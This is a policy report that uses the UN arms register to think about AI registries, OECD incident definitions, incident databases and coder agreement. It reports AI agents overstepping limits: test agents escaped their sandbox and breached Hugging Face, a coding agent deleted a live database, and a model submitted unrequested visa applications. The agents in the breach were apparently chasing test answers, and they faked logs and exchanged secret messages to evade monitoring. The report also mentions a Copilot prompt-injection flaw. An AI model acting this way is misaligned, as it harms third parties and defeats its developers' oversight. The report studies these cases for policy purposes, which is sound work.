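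New technology took longer to add. Experts began discussing armed drones in 2006. In 2013 they advised governments to report drones under the existing aircraft and helicopter categories, and in 2016 they added drones to the aircraft heading. They did not add drones with rotors to a heading until 2022, partly because the 2016 group had seen little evidence of trade in them. The 2013 advice was a sensible stopgap because it let governments know where to report a new weapon before the experts had agreed on a new heading. An AI registry could issue similar rulings on distilled models, for example, while its members debated the definition.

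Some governments resist changes because other bodies use the categories too. In October 2025, Russia told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it was sceptical of widening the register's scope, because others had used the register for purposes such as setting the terms of arms embargoes (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting*, 2025). The 2016 report counts only two embargoes in which the UN Security Council had used the register's definitions, but the concern is reasonable, because a category that a government accepts for voluntary reporting may later determine what it can buy. In December 2025 the Assembly still adapted the scope again, following the recommendations of that year's expert group.

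An AI registry would meet the same resistance if laws or export controls used its reporting threshold. Members would then have a reason to oppose lowering the threshold even when they had no objection to reporting more runs.

### Small arms and the "seven plus one" formula

The longest dispute has been about rifles, machine guns, mortars below 75 mm and other small arms and light weapons. Expert groups have discussed them since 2000. Many governments in Africa and Latin America regard these weapons as a more serious threat than tanks or warships, especially when legal shipments end up with criminals or rebels. These governments have less reason to report to a register that leaves such weapons out.

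Opponents of adding small arms as an eighth category argued in the 2016 group that the existing seven cover weapons needed for offensive operations between states, and that small arms would blur that focus. Supporters replied that the register exists to identify destabilising build-ups, whatever the weapons. Opponents also warned that some governments might stop reporting altogether if they had to disclose their small arms purchases. The new category would also make reporting harder for many countries, because a country that imports no tanks or warships can file a "nil" return, but almost every country buys some rifles.

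The groups moved towards a compromise in stages. In 2003 they let governments add small arms as background information, and in 2006 they supplied an optional form for reporting them. The 2016 group then recommended a trial of "seven plus one", in which governments would report small arms alongside the seven categories but on a separate form. The results would help the next group decide whether to create a full eighth category.

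A decade later, small arms are still the register's "plus one". *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the register, quotes a General Assembly resolution that asks for small arms data from members "in a position to" provide it. By contrast, the Arms Trade Treaty, a binding agreement whose members have filed annual reports since 2016, made small arms a full category from the start.

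That looks like a failure if the aim was an eighth category, but it worked better as a way to collect data during a dispute. By 2016, 88 countries had supplied small arms figures at least once, and the figures for the other seven categories remained comparable because small arms were never included in them. Members of an AI registry could likewise report near misses or synthetic-data compute on a separate form, with a separate total. However, members who find an optional form inconvenient can ignore it indefinitely.

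### Why two reports of one shipment differ

Every shipment between two members should appear in the register twice, once as an export and once as an import. *Citation(s) from the GunPolicy.org literature library* reproduces a passage in which the UN disarmament office calls this "a built-in verification mechanism" but concedes that not all reported transfers match. The figures can differ even when both governments report honestly.

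Mismatches most often start because governments count different things. Members are supposed to report actual transfers, but the 2016 report found that some report the number of weapons they have licensed for export, because they lack data on deliveries. Suppose country A licenses the sale of 40 armoured vehicles to country B in 2023. It ships 24 in 2024, six of which are still at sea at the end of the year, and the remaining 16 in 2025.

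| What a government counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles licensed | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicles shipped | 0 | 24 | 16 |
| Vehicles received | 0 | 18 | 22 |

All three methods give 40 vehicles over three years, but their yearly figures differ in every year. Adding up several years can therefore resolve a difference in timing, but it does not help if the buyer cancels half the order after A has reported the licences, or if A classes the vehicles as armoured combat vehicles and B regards them as ambulances. Governments also leave out some transfers for security reasons, which the 2016 group considered acceptable in a voluntary system.

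Often only one of the two countries in a transfer files a report. No African country reported in 2015, so in that round nobody could check exporters' accounts of shipments to Africa against the buyers'. Between 2012 and 2015, an average of 31 countries a year reported exports but only 27 reported imports, down from 42 a year in the previous four years. American exports to Taiwan could not have a matching entry because Taiwan is not a UN member and cannot file a report.

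A developer's and its cloud provider's reports on a training run would differ in the same way if the provider reported the chip-hours reserved and the developer reported those used. The parties would need to agree which of the two to count, and which year to assign to a run that starts in November and ends in February. They would also need someone to ask about discrepancies; the arms register has never had an inspector with the power to settle them.

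### Participation since 1993

Participation peaked in the early 2000s, when more than 120 countries reported in a year. It fell steeply from 2008 and has only partly recovered. The figures below for years before 2022 come from the 2016 expert group and UNIDIR. Those from 2022 onward come from *Status of Reporting*, the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat's slides, which Nijs (2026) presented in August.

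| Year of reporting | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2002 | More than 120 |
| 2007 | 113 |
| 2012 | 52 |
| 2015 | 54 |
| 2022 | 65 |
| 2023 | 79 |
| 2024 | 72 |
| 2025 | 76 |
| 2026, by 23 August | 72 |

These totals change over time because many governments report late. By September 2022, UNIDIR had found only 40 reports for that year and warned that the total could be the lowest in the register's history. Another 25 arrived later. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, gave 65 reports for 2024 in its yearbook but 71 in a note of February 2026.

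Nearly four-fifths of the fall in reports between 2007 and 2015 was in nil returns, which countries file when they have traded no weapons in the seven categories. Nil returns fell from about 60 (53% of 113 reports) to about 14 (26% of 54), while reports with data fell from about 53 to 40. This explains how the register could lose half its participants and still, by the UN's estimate, cover around 90% of the world's international arms transfers.

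The missing nil returns still matter because, as with the chemical declarations, a country that files nothing may still have something to report. To bring these countries back, the 2016 group recommended a "rolling" nil return, which a government with no plans to trade such weapons can file once for up to three years. The UN counts that government as a participant in each of those years. This makes reporting easier, but recent totals are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, and some of the recovery since 2015 may come from the new way of counting.

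### Why governments stopped reporting

No country has voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on the register, but 69 of the 163 countries that voted for the 2011 or 2013 resolution filed no report between 2011 and 2015. Lack of support in principle therefore doesn't explain the decline in reporting. The 2016 group considered several explanations.

The most prominent explanation for the fall in reporting was the absence of small arms. It fits the regional pattern, since the number of African countries reporting fell from 17 in 2003 to none in 2015. But there is little evidence from governments themselves, because only five countries and the EU replied when the UN asked members after 2013 whether the absence of small arms affected their decision to report. Small arms were not part of the register in 2001 either, yet 17 African countries took part that year, so the absence of small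 arms cannot be the whole explanation.

Some members consider the register unfair because countries are asked to report tanks they import but only invited to report tanks they build themselves. This could discourage importers from taking part, but the difference also existed when participation was at its highest.

Administrative weakness probably explains more. To report, a government has to collect figures from customs, the armed forces and the arms industry, and many governments have no procedure for this. The UN held ten regional workshops between 2001 and 2009, five of them in Africa, and participation was high for much of that period. The timing suggests that governments are more likely to report when someone regularly asks them and shows them how, though it doesn't prove that the workshops caused the high numbers.

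People also blame the decline on the number of overlapping reports, particularly since the Arms Trade Treaty began collecting similar data. The treaty cannot have caused the original decline, which began eight years before its first annual reports were due in 2016. Overlap may even have helped in Europe, where countries have made a political commitment to exchange their UN reports through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body, and participation is among the highest. Once a government has produced the report for one institution, sending it to another takes little extra work. The treaty's form now includes a box that lets a government pass its report on to the UN register, and 41 of the 70 governments that had reported their 2025 trade by August 2026 ticked it.

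The treaty makes reporting a legal duty, but a smaller share of reports now arrives than a decade ago. When its members met in 2016, they had received 72% of the reports due for the previous year. At the same stage in 2026 the figure was 61%, which is still better than the register's 37% of UN members. The treaty also lets governments keep their reports from the public. They withheld 8% of the reports for 2015 and 30% of those for 2025. In August 2022, UNIDIR noted that the treaty had 63 reports and the register 40, but only 41 of the treaty's were public. Confidentiality may persuade some governments to report, but outsiders gain little from the withheld reports.

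### China's absence over Taiwan

The most serious loss of a participant was China, for reasons unrelated to the categories. China reported every year from 1993 to 1997, then stopped in protest at US reports that included arms exports to Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces and objected to the island being listed as a recipient in a register of transfers between states. It also considered the sales illegal.

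China did not report to the register for nine rounds. It resumed in 2007, after the United States had stopped listing Taiwan, and its foreign ministry gave that change as the reason. By 2016 the director of the ministry's arms control department was a member of the expert group.

China and the United States disagreed over whether a UN document could name Taiwan as a buyer in a way that made it look like a state. Redefining a tank or a warship could not have settled this, because both governments knew what the United States had sold. The register regained China, one of the world's largest arms traders, but lost the record of US sales to Taiwan, a major customer. In 1992, Taiwan had bought 150 F-16 fighters from the United States, a purchase of the size the register was meant to reveal.

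The trade-off was probably worthwhile for the register, since US sales to Taiwan are public through other channels while much of China's trade is not. But it set a troubling precedent, because a large member had changed another member's report by withdrawing its own.

An AI registry could quickly run into the same dispute. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so it would appear in any record of where chips come from, and a "country" column for data centres would raise the question of what to call it. The parties could avoid some of this by listing entries under company and site instead of state. They would still have to decide whether Taiwan's authorities could file their own reports. They would be wise to settle such questions before the first report, because a participant that feels insulted may leave even if it agrees with every technical definition.

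### Whether loose definitions were enough

The main argument for using the register as a model is its coverage. According to UNIDIR, all of the 20 largest arms exporters between 2012 and 2021 have published export data through the register or the Arms Trade Treaty. Together they accounted for about 98% of international transfers by volume. Only a handful of them had published such data 30 years earlier. Governments achieved this without first agreeing on how to treat small arms and drones, or on exactly when a transfer takes place. By the disarmament office's count, 175 countries have now reported at least once.

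This success comes partly from the structure of the market. A few countries export most of the weapons, and an exporter's report covers a shipment even if the buyer reports nothing. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few countries and companies, so a voluntary registry could cover most large training runs with a small number of participants. However, the absence of any one of them would leave a large gap. The concentration would also leave most entries without a second report to check them against, so even a registry with high coverage could contain unverified figures.

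The opposing case starts from the register's purpose, which is to reveal dangerous accumulations of weapons. The number of tanks a country has changes according to a simple sum:

change in holdings = imports + domestic production − exports − losses.

The UN asks countries to report arms imports and exports to the register, but reporting production is optional. A country that imports 100 tanks reports them, while one that builds 100 of the same tanks for its own army can file a nil return, although its army has grown by as much. Only four countries gave figures for domestic production in their 2022 reports.

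Licensed production widens the gap. If D buys the design and parts from abroad and assembles the tanks at home, governments do not treat the finished tanks as an international transfer. UNIDIR notes that many countries are turning to such arrangements. The register could therefore still cover 90% of transfers while transfers became a smaller part of how countries arm.

This serious problem comes from the events that the register leaves out, not from loose definitions of the weapons. The category boundaries are fairly precise, down to the millimetre and the tonne. Expert groups have known about the problem from the beginning. Every group since 1994 has discussed giving domestic production the same status as imports, but none has agreed to do so. The only change came in 2022, when the group drew up a reference form for governments that choose to report domestic production.

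An AI registry that listed only released models would have a similar gap, because it would omit the models that companies keep for their own use, even with a better definition of "frontier". Members of the arms register adjusted its thresholds for artillery in 2003 and warships in 2006, which suggests that members can change a threshold after reporting has begun. They have had far less success in adding a class of activity that some of them preferred to leave out at the start.

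## The OECD's definitions of an AI incident and the public databases

The OECD published definitions of "AI incident" and related terms in May 2024 and a standard set of reporting fields in 2025. Governments can adopt as much of either as they like. The OECD also runs a public database of AI incidents. It collects news articles and uses language models to identify those that describe incidents, rather than depending on government reports as the UN arms register does.

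### How the OECD settled its terms

In March 2022, OECD staff discussed a global incident tracker in Singapore with technology companies, banks and government officials. That July and August, they tested a draft definition at two workshops with participants from the European Commission, NIST and the AI Incident Database. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) records several disagreements from these meetings. Some participants wanted the definition to cover human rights violations, while others warned that these may cause no demonstrable tangible harm. Participants also doubted that everyone could agree on a short definition of "harm". They suggested agreeing instead on a process in which the people affected and the people responsible would assess each case.

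The OECD defines an AI incident by listing types of harm. Its staff first compared more than 30 standards, laws and frameworks from other fields, and found that "incident" often covers events that hurt nobody. The international scale for nuclear events calls the less severe levels incidents and the more severe ones accidents. EU rules on medical devices count any malfunction of a device on the market as an incident. The OECD instead reserves the word for actual harm, unlike several industries that already report incidents, so a nuclear regulator could easily misread its figures.

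An early version of the OECD's definitions had four levels: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. An event counted as a near miss only if luck, rather than a safety measure, had prevented the harm. The experts later merged near misses into hazards because they saw no objective way to decide how close an event had come to causing harm. This removed a difficult judgment but put events that had happened in the same category as faults that had not yet caused any event.

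The OECD says experts and government delegates deliberated for more than 18 months. Officials from the European Commission, NIST and the White House co-chaired the expert group with a researcher from Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute. The OECD's digital policy committee approved the definitions on 14 March 2024, the day after the European Parliament adopted the AI Act. The OECD's definition of a serious incident closely follows the Act's, but it adds labour and intellectual property rights and counts only serious breaches of rights. By borrowing from a nearly finished law, the OECD brought the two definitions closer without a separate negotiation.

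### What the definitions cover

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines five terms. Each covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" that results from the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems.

| Term | Harm | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Actual | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
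| Serious AI incident | Actual | Death or serious harm to health; "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of the same rights or laws; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | Actual | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources |
| AI hazard | Potential | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
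| Serious AI hazard | Potential | Could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster |

Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident must lead to harm "directly or indirectly". Without "indirectly", a registry could exclude any case in which a person acted between the AI system's output and the harm. If a diagnostic tool recommends the wrong treatment and a doctor gives it, harming the patient, the case is still an AI incident. The word "use" in the definition also covers deliberate misuse. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a case in which scammers used AI-generated images and videos to convince a woman that she was talking to Brad Pitt, and she paid them 830,000 euros. The AI tools worked as the scammers intended, but the case is an incident because financial loss counts as harm to property.

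The definition sets no minimum for how much the AI system must contribute to the harm. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot only to correct the spelling in an email, and the victim would have paid anyway. One country could record this as an AI incident and another as ordinary fraud, and both could cite the definition in support.

"Development" covers harm that happens before a product is released. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model in breach of copyright. A training run could therefore appear in a registry of runs and also count as an incident. But whether the run breaks the law depends on the country, and the same is true of violations of many other rights in the definition. An employer that monitors its staff with facial recognition, for example, might cause an incident only in countries that ban the practice.

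The categories of harm also depend partly on national law. An attack on an election counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as critical infrastructure, and as harm to a community in others. Two countries that classify elections differently would each count one incident, but their combined figures would put identical attacks in different categories.

A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to qualify as a serious incident. A three-day power cut might fail this test because engineers restored the supply. It could still qualify if someone died or businesses suffered serious losses, so a registry would need to record those consequences separately.

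The OECD's definition of a hazard depends on the word "plausibly" but sets no minimum probability or time limit, so it covers both a car that nearly hit a pedestrian yesterday and a model that might help someone attack a power grid in five years. It also covers most losses of control that do no damage. The 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted would probably count as a hazard, however seriously a security agency took them.

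### Twenty-nine fields, seven of them mandatory

The OECD's reporting framework determines what a report should contain once an event meets the definitions. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept 10 fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others they considered essential.

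Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The OECD framework makes the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed or deployed it optional. A report can therefore satisfy the framework without giving enough information to count incidents by year or country, or to recognise that two reports describe the same event. The fields are optional because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a victim of a deepfake may not know which program made it. A registry for companies and governments, which usually know these things, should make the four fields mandatory and accept "unknown" as an answer. The framework lets anyone who builds a reporting form add mandatory fields.

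Countries are also free to choose which incidents and hazards they deal with and to define "serious" for themselves, so although the severity field is mandatory, they don't have to use the same scale. The 2023 stocktaking explained why a common scale is difficult. Severity is vague and subjective if it isn't defined with numbers, but numerical thresholds are arbitrary, and a loss of $100,000 means something different in Switzerland and in Malawi.

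As with training compute, countries could apply their own thresholds if reports gave the underlying figures. The framework has a field for deaths, injuries, economic losses and the number of people affected, but filling it in is optional.

The framework is meant to complement national reporting systems. The EU and California, for example, have reporting duties with narrower definitions. Perset, Aranda and Rispal invited national authorities to test the framework and thought that differences in what countries report would help governments understand how perceptions of incidents vary. Those differences are useful for research, but they make it unreliable to add national totals together. The OECD also planned to test the framework by letting the public submit reports to its monitor.

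### How the OECD's monitor classifies the news

A news-tracking company sends the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor news articles grouped by event. Language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. Human editors could not easily read that much news, and a model can apply the same instructions to articles from every country.

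The method's main weakness is how it decides what counts as one event. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may treat later coverage as a new event. Suppose a hospital's AI system gives a patient the wrong diagnosis. Newspapers report it on 1 and 3 June, the family sues on 20 June, and a court rules in September. The monitor could list three incidents, although only one patient was harmed. Mengesha and colleagues also found entries that describe general patterns or possible vulnerabilities instead of a particular event.

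Models can also misread the articles. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used a language model to extract what organisations had done after incidents. A second model checked 375 of these statements against the original articles and judged 325 of them faithful. Most of the errors were dropped hedges or missing attributions to a source, and they were concentrated in articles in languages other than English. The monitor's task is different, but the same kinds of error would matter there. A model that drops "allegedly" turns a hazard or an accusation into an incident, and an international registry should not be less accurate for countries that do not publish in English.

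The entry on the US–China talks of May 2026 shows how broadly the monitor can apply "hazard". According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks*, the US Treasury Secretary announced negotiations on protocols to stop the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. According to the explanation, also AI-generated, no harm had occurred and the talks were an effort to reduce risk, but the story is an "AI Hazard" because it concerns plausible future harm. The explanation limits the monitor's "Complementary Information" label to news about a past event.

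That label is hard to reconcile with the OECD's definition of a hazard as an event in which AI systems could plausibly lead to harm. Negotiations to prevent cyberattacks do not make cyberattacks more likely. The best defence of the label is that Perset and Aranda include "AI-related risks" among hazards, so the entry could refer to the risk that prompted the talks. But that risk existed before the two governments met. If the monitor adds a hazard whenever politicians discuss one, its total will rise as governments pay more attention to safety. One entry cannot show how common such labels are. The OECD also warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official views. Anyone who uses the hazard figures should read a sample of the entries first.

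### Trackers with human editors

Members of the public submit articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether they describe a distinct incident. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. The database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. This is broader than the OECD's definition because it includes near misses and unproven allegations, such as those in a newly filed lawsuit. The OECD's 2022 draft had "allegedly" in brackets, but the final definition left it out. The difference is smaller in practice, since a monitor that draws on news reports also depends largely on allegations.

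*The Agent Incident Registry* has stricter rules for a narrower subject. Each record needs a source that the curators could retrieve and a supporting quotation. The registry leaves out deepfakes, so the Brad Pitt scam would not qualify, but it includes security flaws that researchers have only demonstrated. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. A month later, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, which the registry counts as actual harm. In the OECD's terms, the Copilot case is a hazard and the Replit case is an incident.

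| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Actual harm, with hazards counted separately | Alleged harm and near harm | Harm, attacks and demonstrated flaws involving AI agents |
| Who classifies | Language models | Human editors | A curator and a second reviewer |
| Who runs it | An intergovernmental body | A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative | Researchers at the software company Anaconda |
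| Entries in 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring) | 1,460 (spring) | 487 (September) |

In spring 2026, the OECD's monitor had about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. If hazards are included, which is arguably fairer because the database accepts near misses, the monitor had ten times as many entries. These are running totals, not annual figures, and they depend on the rules for merging reports. The curators of the Agent Incident Registry began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates to reach 487 records. Without merging, the total would have been almost a quarter higher.

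The gap can be even wider for a single subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor; 141 from AIAAIC, a repository that also covers controversies about algorithms and automation; and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The smaller databases may have held more such cases, because these figures exclude duplicates. Still, researchers who consulted only one database could reach very different conclusions about how often AI harms children, depending on which one they chose.

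Each organisation's funding and interests affect how far outsiders can trust its records. Member governments fund the OECD, which gives it a stable income but makes it answerable to states that may appear in its data. A non-profit depends less on governments but has to find its own money and volunteers. A company's researchers may know the technology well but have a commercial interest in the problems they document. Outsiders can check the work of any of the three if it publishes its evidence and merging rules, as the Agent Incident Registry does.

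The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database also have separate owners but are not fully independent of each other. According to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organisation UL, two of its researchers drew on their experience developing the database when they advised the OECD on its definitions. One of them, Sean McGregor, also co-wrote Mengesha and colleagues' comparison of the two. This collaboration probably improved the definitions, but it means that similar categories in the two databases are not evidence that separate groups arrived at the same answer.

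Shared news sources also make it harder to estimate how many incidents the databases have missed. Researchers can estimate this from two lists if the lists are independent. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 200, and 50 are on both. The second list has found half of the incidents on the first, so if it finds half of all incidents, the true total is about 400. If both lists draw on the same newspapers, however, they will share more incidents than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. The Agent Incident Registry rejects this kind of estimate for its own data because its sources overlap.

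### What the totals leave out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell somebody who will report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge it to be in scope. Small differences at each stage multiply. If 90% of cases pass each stage in one country and 70% in another, the first country's share of recorded cases is 0.9^6, or 53%, and the second's is 0.7^6, or 12%. With equal amounts of harm, the first country would appear to have more than four times as many incidents.

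Companies also attract different amounts of attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked incidents to companies that file reports with the US financial regulator, and warned that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was outside the study's sample but had more recorded incidents than any company in it except Alphabet. Heavier use and more press coverage could explain much of OpenAI's high count.

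Mandatory reports can avoid some of these problems. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about nine per million miles to about five. A news database could not have shown the falling rate, because it has neither complete crash reports nor the mileage.

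### Measuring agreement between coders

Even with a clear definition and complete information, two people may classify the same report differently. The usual chance-corrected score for two coders is Cohen's kappa, and the correction matters most when one category is rare:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports and each marks 10 as serious. They agree on 88 of the reports.

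| | Ben: serious | Ben: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: serious | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ana: not serious | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If both had picked their 10 reports at random, they would both have marked a given report as serious with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both as not serious with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

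The agreement rate of 88% is high mostly because the coders agreed on reports that were obviously minor. Of the 16 reports that at least one coder marked as serious, both marked only four. A third coder who marked every report as not serious would agree with Ana on 90 reports, more than Ben did, yet the kappa between them would be zero. If serious cases were common and each coder had marked 50 reports as serious, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

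Ana and Ben also report the same total, 10 serious incidents each. If they worked for two national authorities, their governments could publish identical figures and conclude that they were applying the definition the same way. They would discover the difference only if both authorities classified the same reports.

### How consistently people classify AI incidents

Jiao and colleagues ran such a test on 150 of their incidents involving children. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, for questions with several categories. Agreement between two coders was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what had gone wrong. By a common convention, researchers should draw firm conclusions only above 0.8 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.8. The coders had most difficulty with distinctions that are themselves disputed, such as whether a person had used a system improperly or maliciously.

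Their lowest score, a kappa of 0.58, was for a flag marking cases where harm could not be confirmed from the reports but a bad outcome was plausible. The two measures are not exactly comparable, but the result suggests that potential harm is harder to judge than the type of harm. The OECD's definition of a hazard depends on the same judgment, and its experts had counted near misses as hazards partly to avoid subjective decisions.

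The coding rules themselves cause some disagreements. In one of the study's cases, an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The study classified this as a loss of liberty because he was not physically injured. Another study could reasonably have chosen psychological harm. Requiring one main type of harm per incident makes incidents easier to total, but it forces coders to make choices like this.

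More precise questions do not guarantee agreement either. Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether database entries matched a tightly worded description, such as an autonomous vehicle causing injury or property damage. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.81. Three or four human raters per question are too few to establish that the model was as reliable as a person. But the results suggest that machine classification is not the main obstacle to consistent data, since people given the same question often disagree too.

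An earlier test was less favourable to machines. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the researchers who had designed a taxonomy of AI security incidents used it to tag five cases. On average, the tags they shared made up 71% of all the tags they used. The overlap between ChatGPT and the human coders was about 55%. Five cases is a very small sample, and models have improved greatly since 2024. People who design a taxonomy also probably apply it more consistently than a regulator who learns it from a manual.

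Classification also takes a lot of work. The AI Incident Database has a detailed taxonomy of the goals, methods and technical failures behind each incident, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that only 188 incidents had been classified under it. A registry with many optional categories may therefore have consistent data for only a small, unrepresentative part of its records.

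Even if incidents were coded consistently, counting them would not give a complete picture of risk. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read, ranked first among experts but twelfth by incidents. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among experts and second by incidents. Agreement between the rankings, measured by kappa, was 0.20, with a margin of error that included zero. The experts may have been wrong, but successful attacks are also easier to hide from journalists than a chatbot's false statements.

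The Agent Incident Registry publishes no agreement score because its second reviewer could see the first curator's labels. Instead, its curators marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable on whether an AI agent had itself acted. Among the 380 records they attributed to an agent's actions, 33% involved actual harm. That figure could range from 27% to 42%, depending on how the debatable cases were resolved. An international registry could publish the same kind of range for serious incidents, so that governments could see how much of the difference between two countries' figures might come from how incidents were classified.

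## The Hugging Face breach under different reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, while California officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold. The main reporting rules differ in how much harm an event must cause to be reportable and in how they treat events during testing.

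### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They escaped through a software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

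Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without outside help. It announced the breach on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack with its own test and say so publicly. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. It was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data.

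METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an outside investigation in late August. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents had left secret messages for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.

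### Why California did not require a report

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of event, any one of which qualifies as a critical safety incident.

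| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The conduct fits, but the damage appears far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
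| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or evading the developer's control. The breach therefore matches every part of the definition except the scale of harm.

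The deception clause comes closest to covering the breach, because the agents seem to have used deception against OpenAI's monitoring by faking their logs. The law excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's reading, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, is therefore too broad.

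A dispute over this clause would then depend on whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law provides no way to measure that. Hundreds of agents escaped control and cooperated in an attack on a real company, which is some evidence of such a risk. But they were searching for test answers, which is much less serious than causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Developers make the first judgment under the law, and they could reach either conclusion in good faith. The public may also file reports, but the state doesn't have to review them.

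All four clauses apply only to models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If OpenAI's models were below that threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a fatal incident. The law only encourages reports about smaller models.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither statement addresses the deception clause, but the officials are right about the clauses that require an injury.

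Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, counted unrequested autonomous behaviour by a model as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that SB 1047's mandatory audits could have helped the state address such losses of control. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

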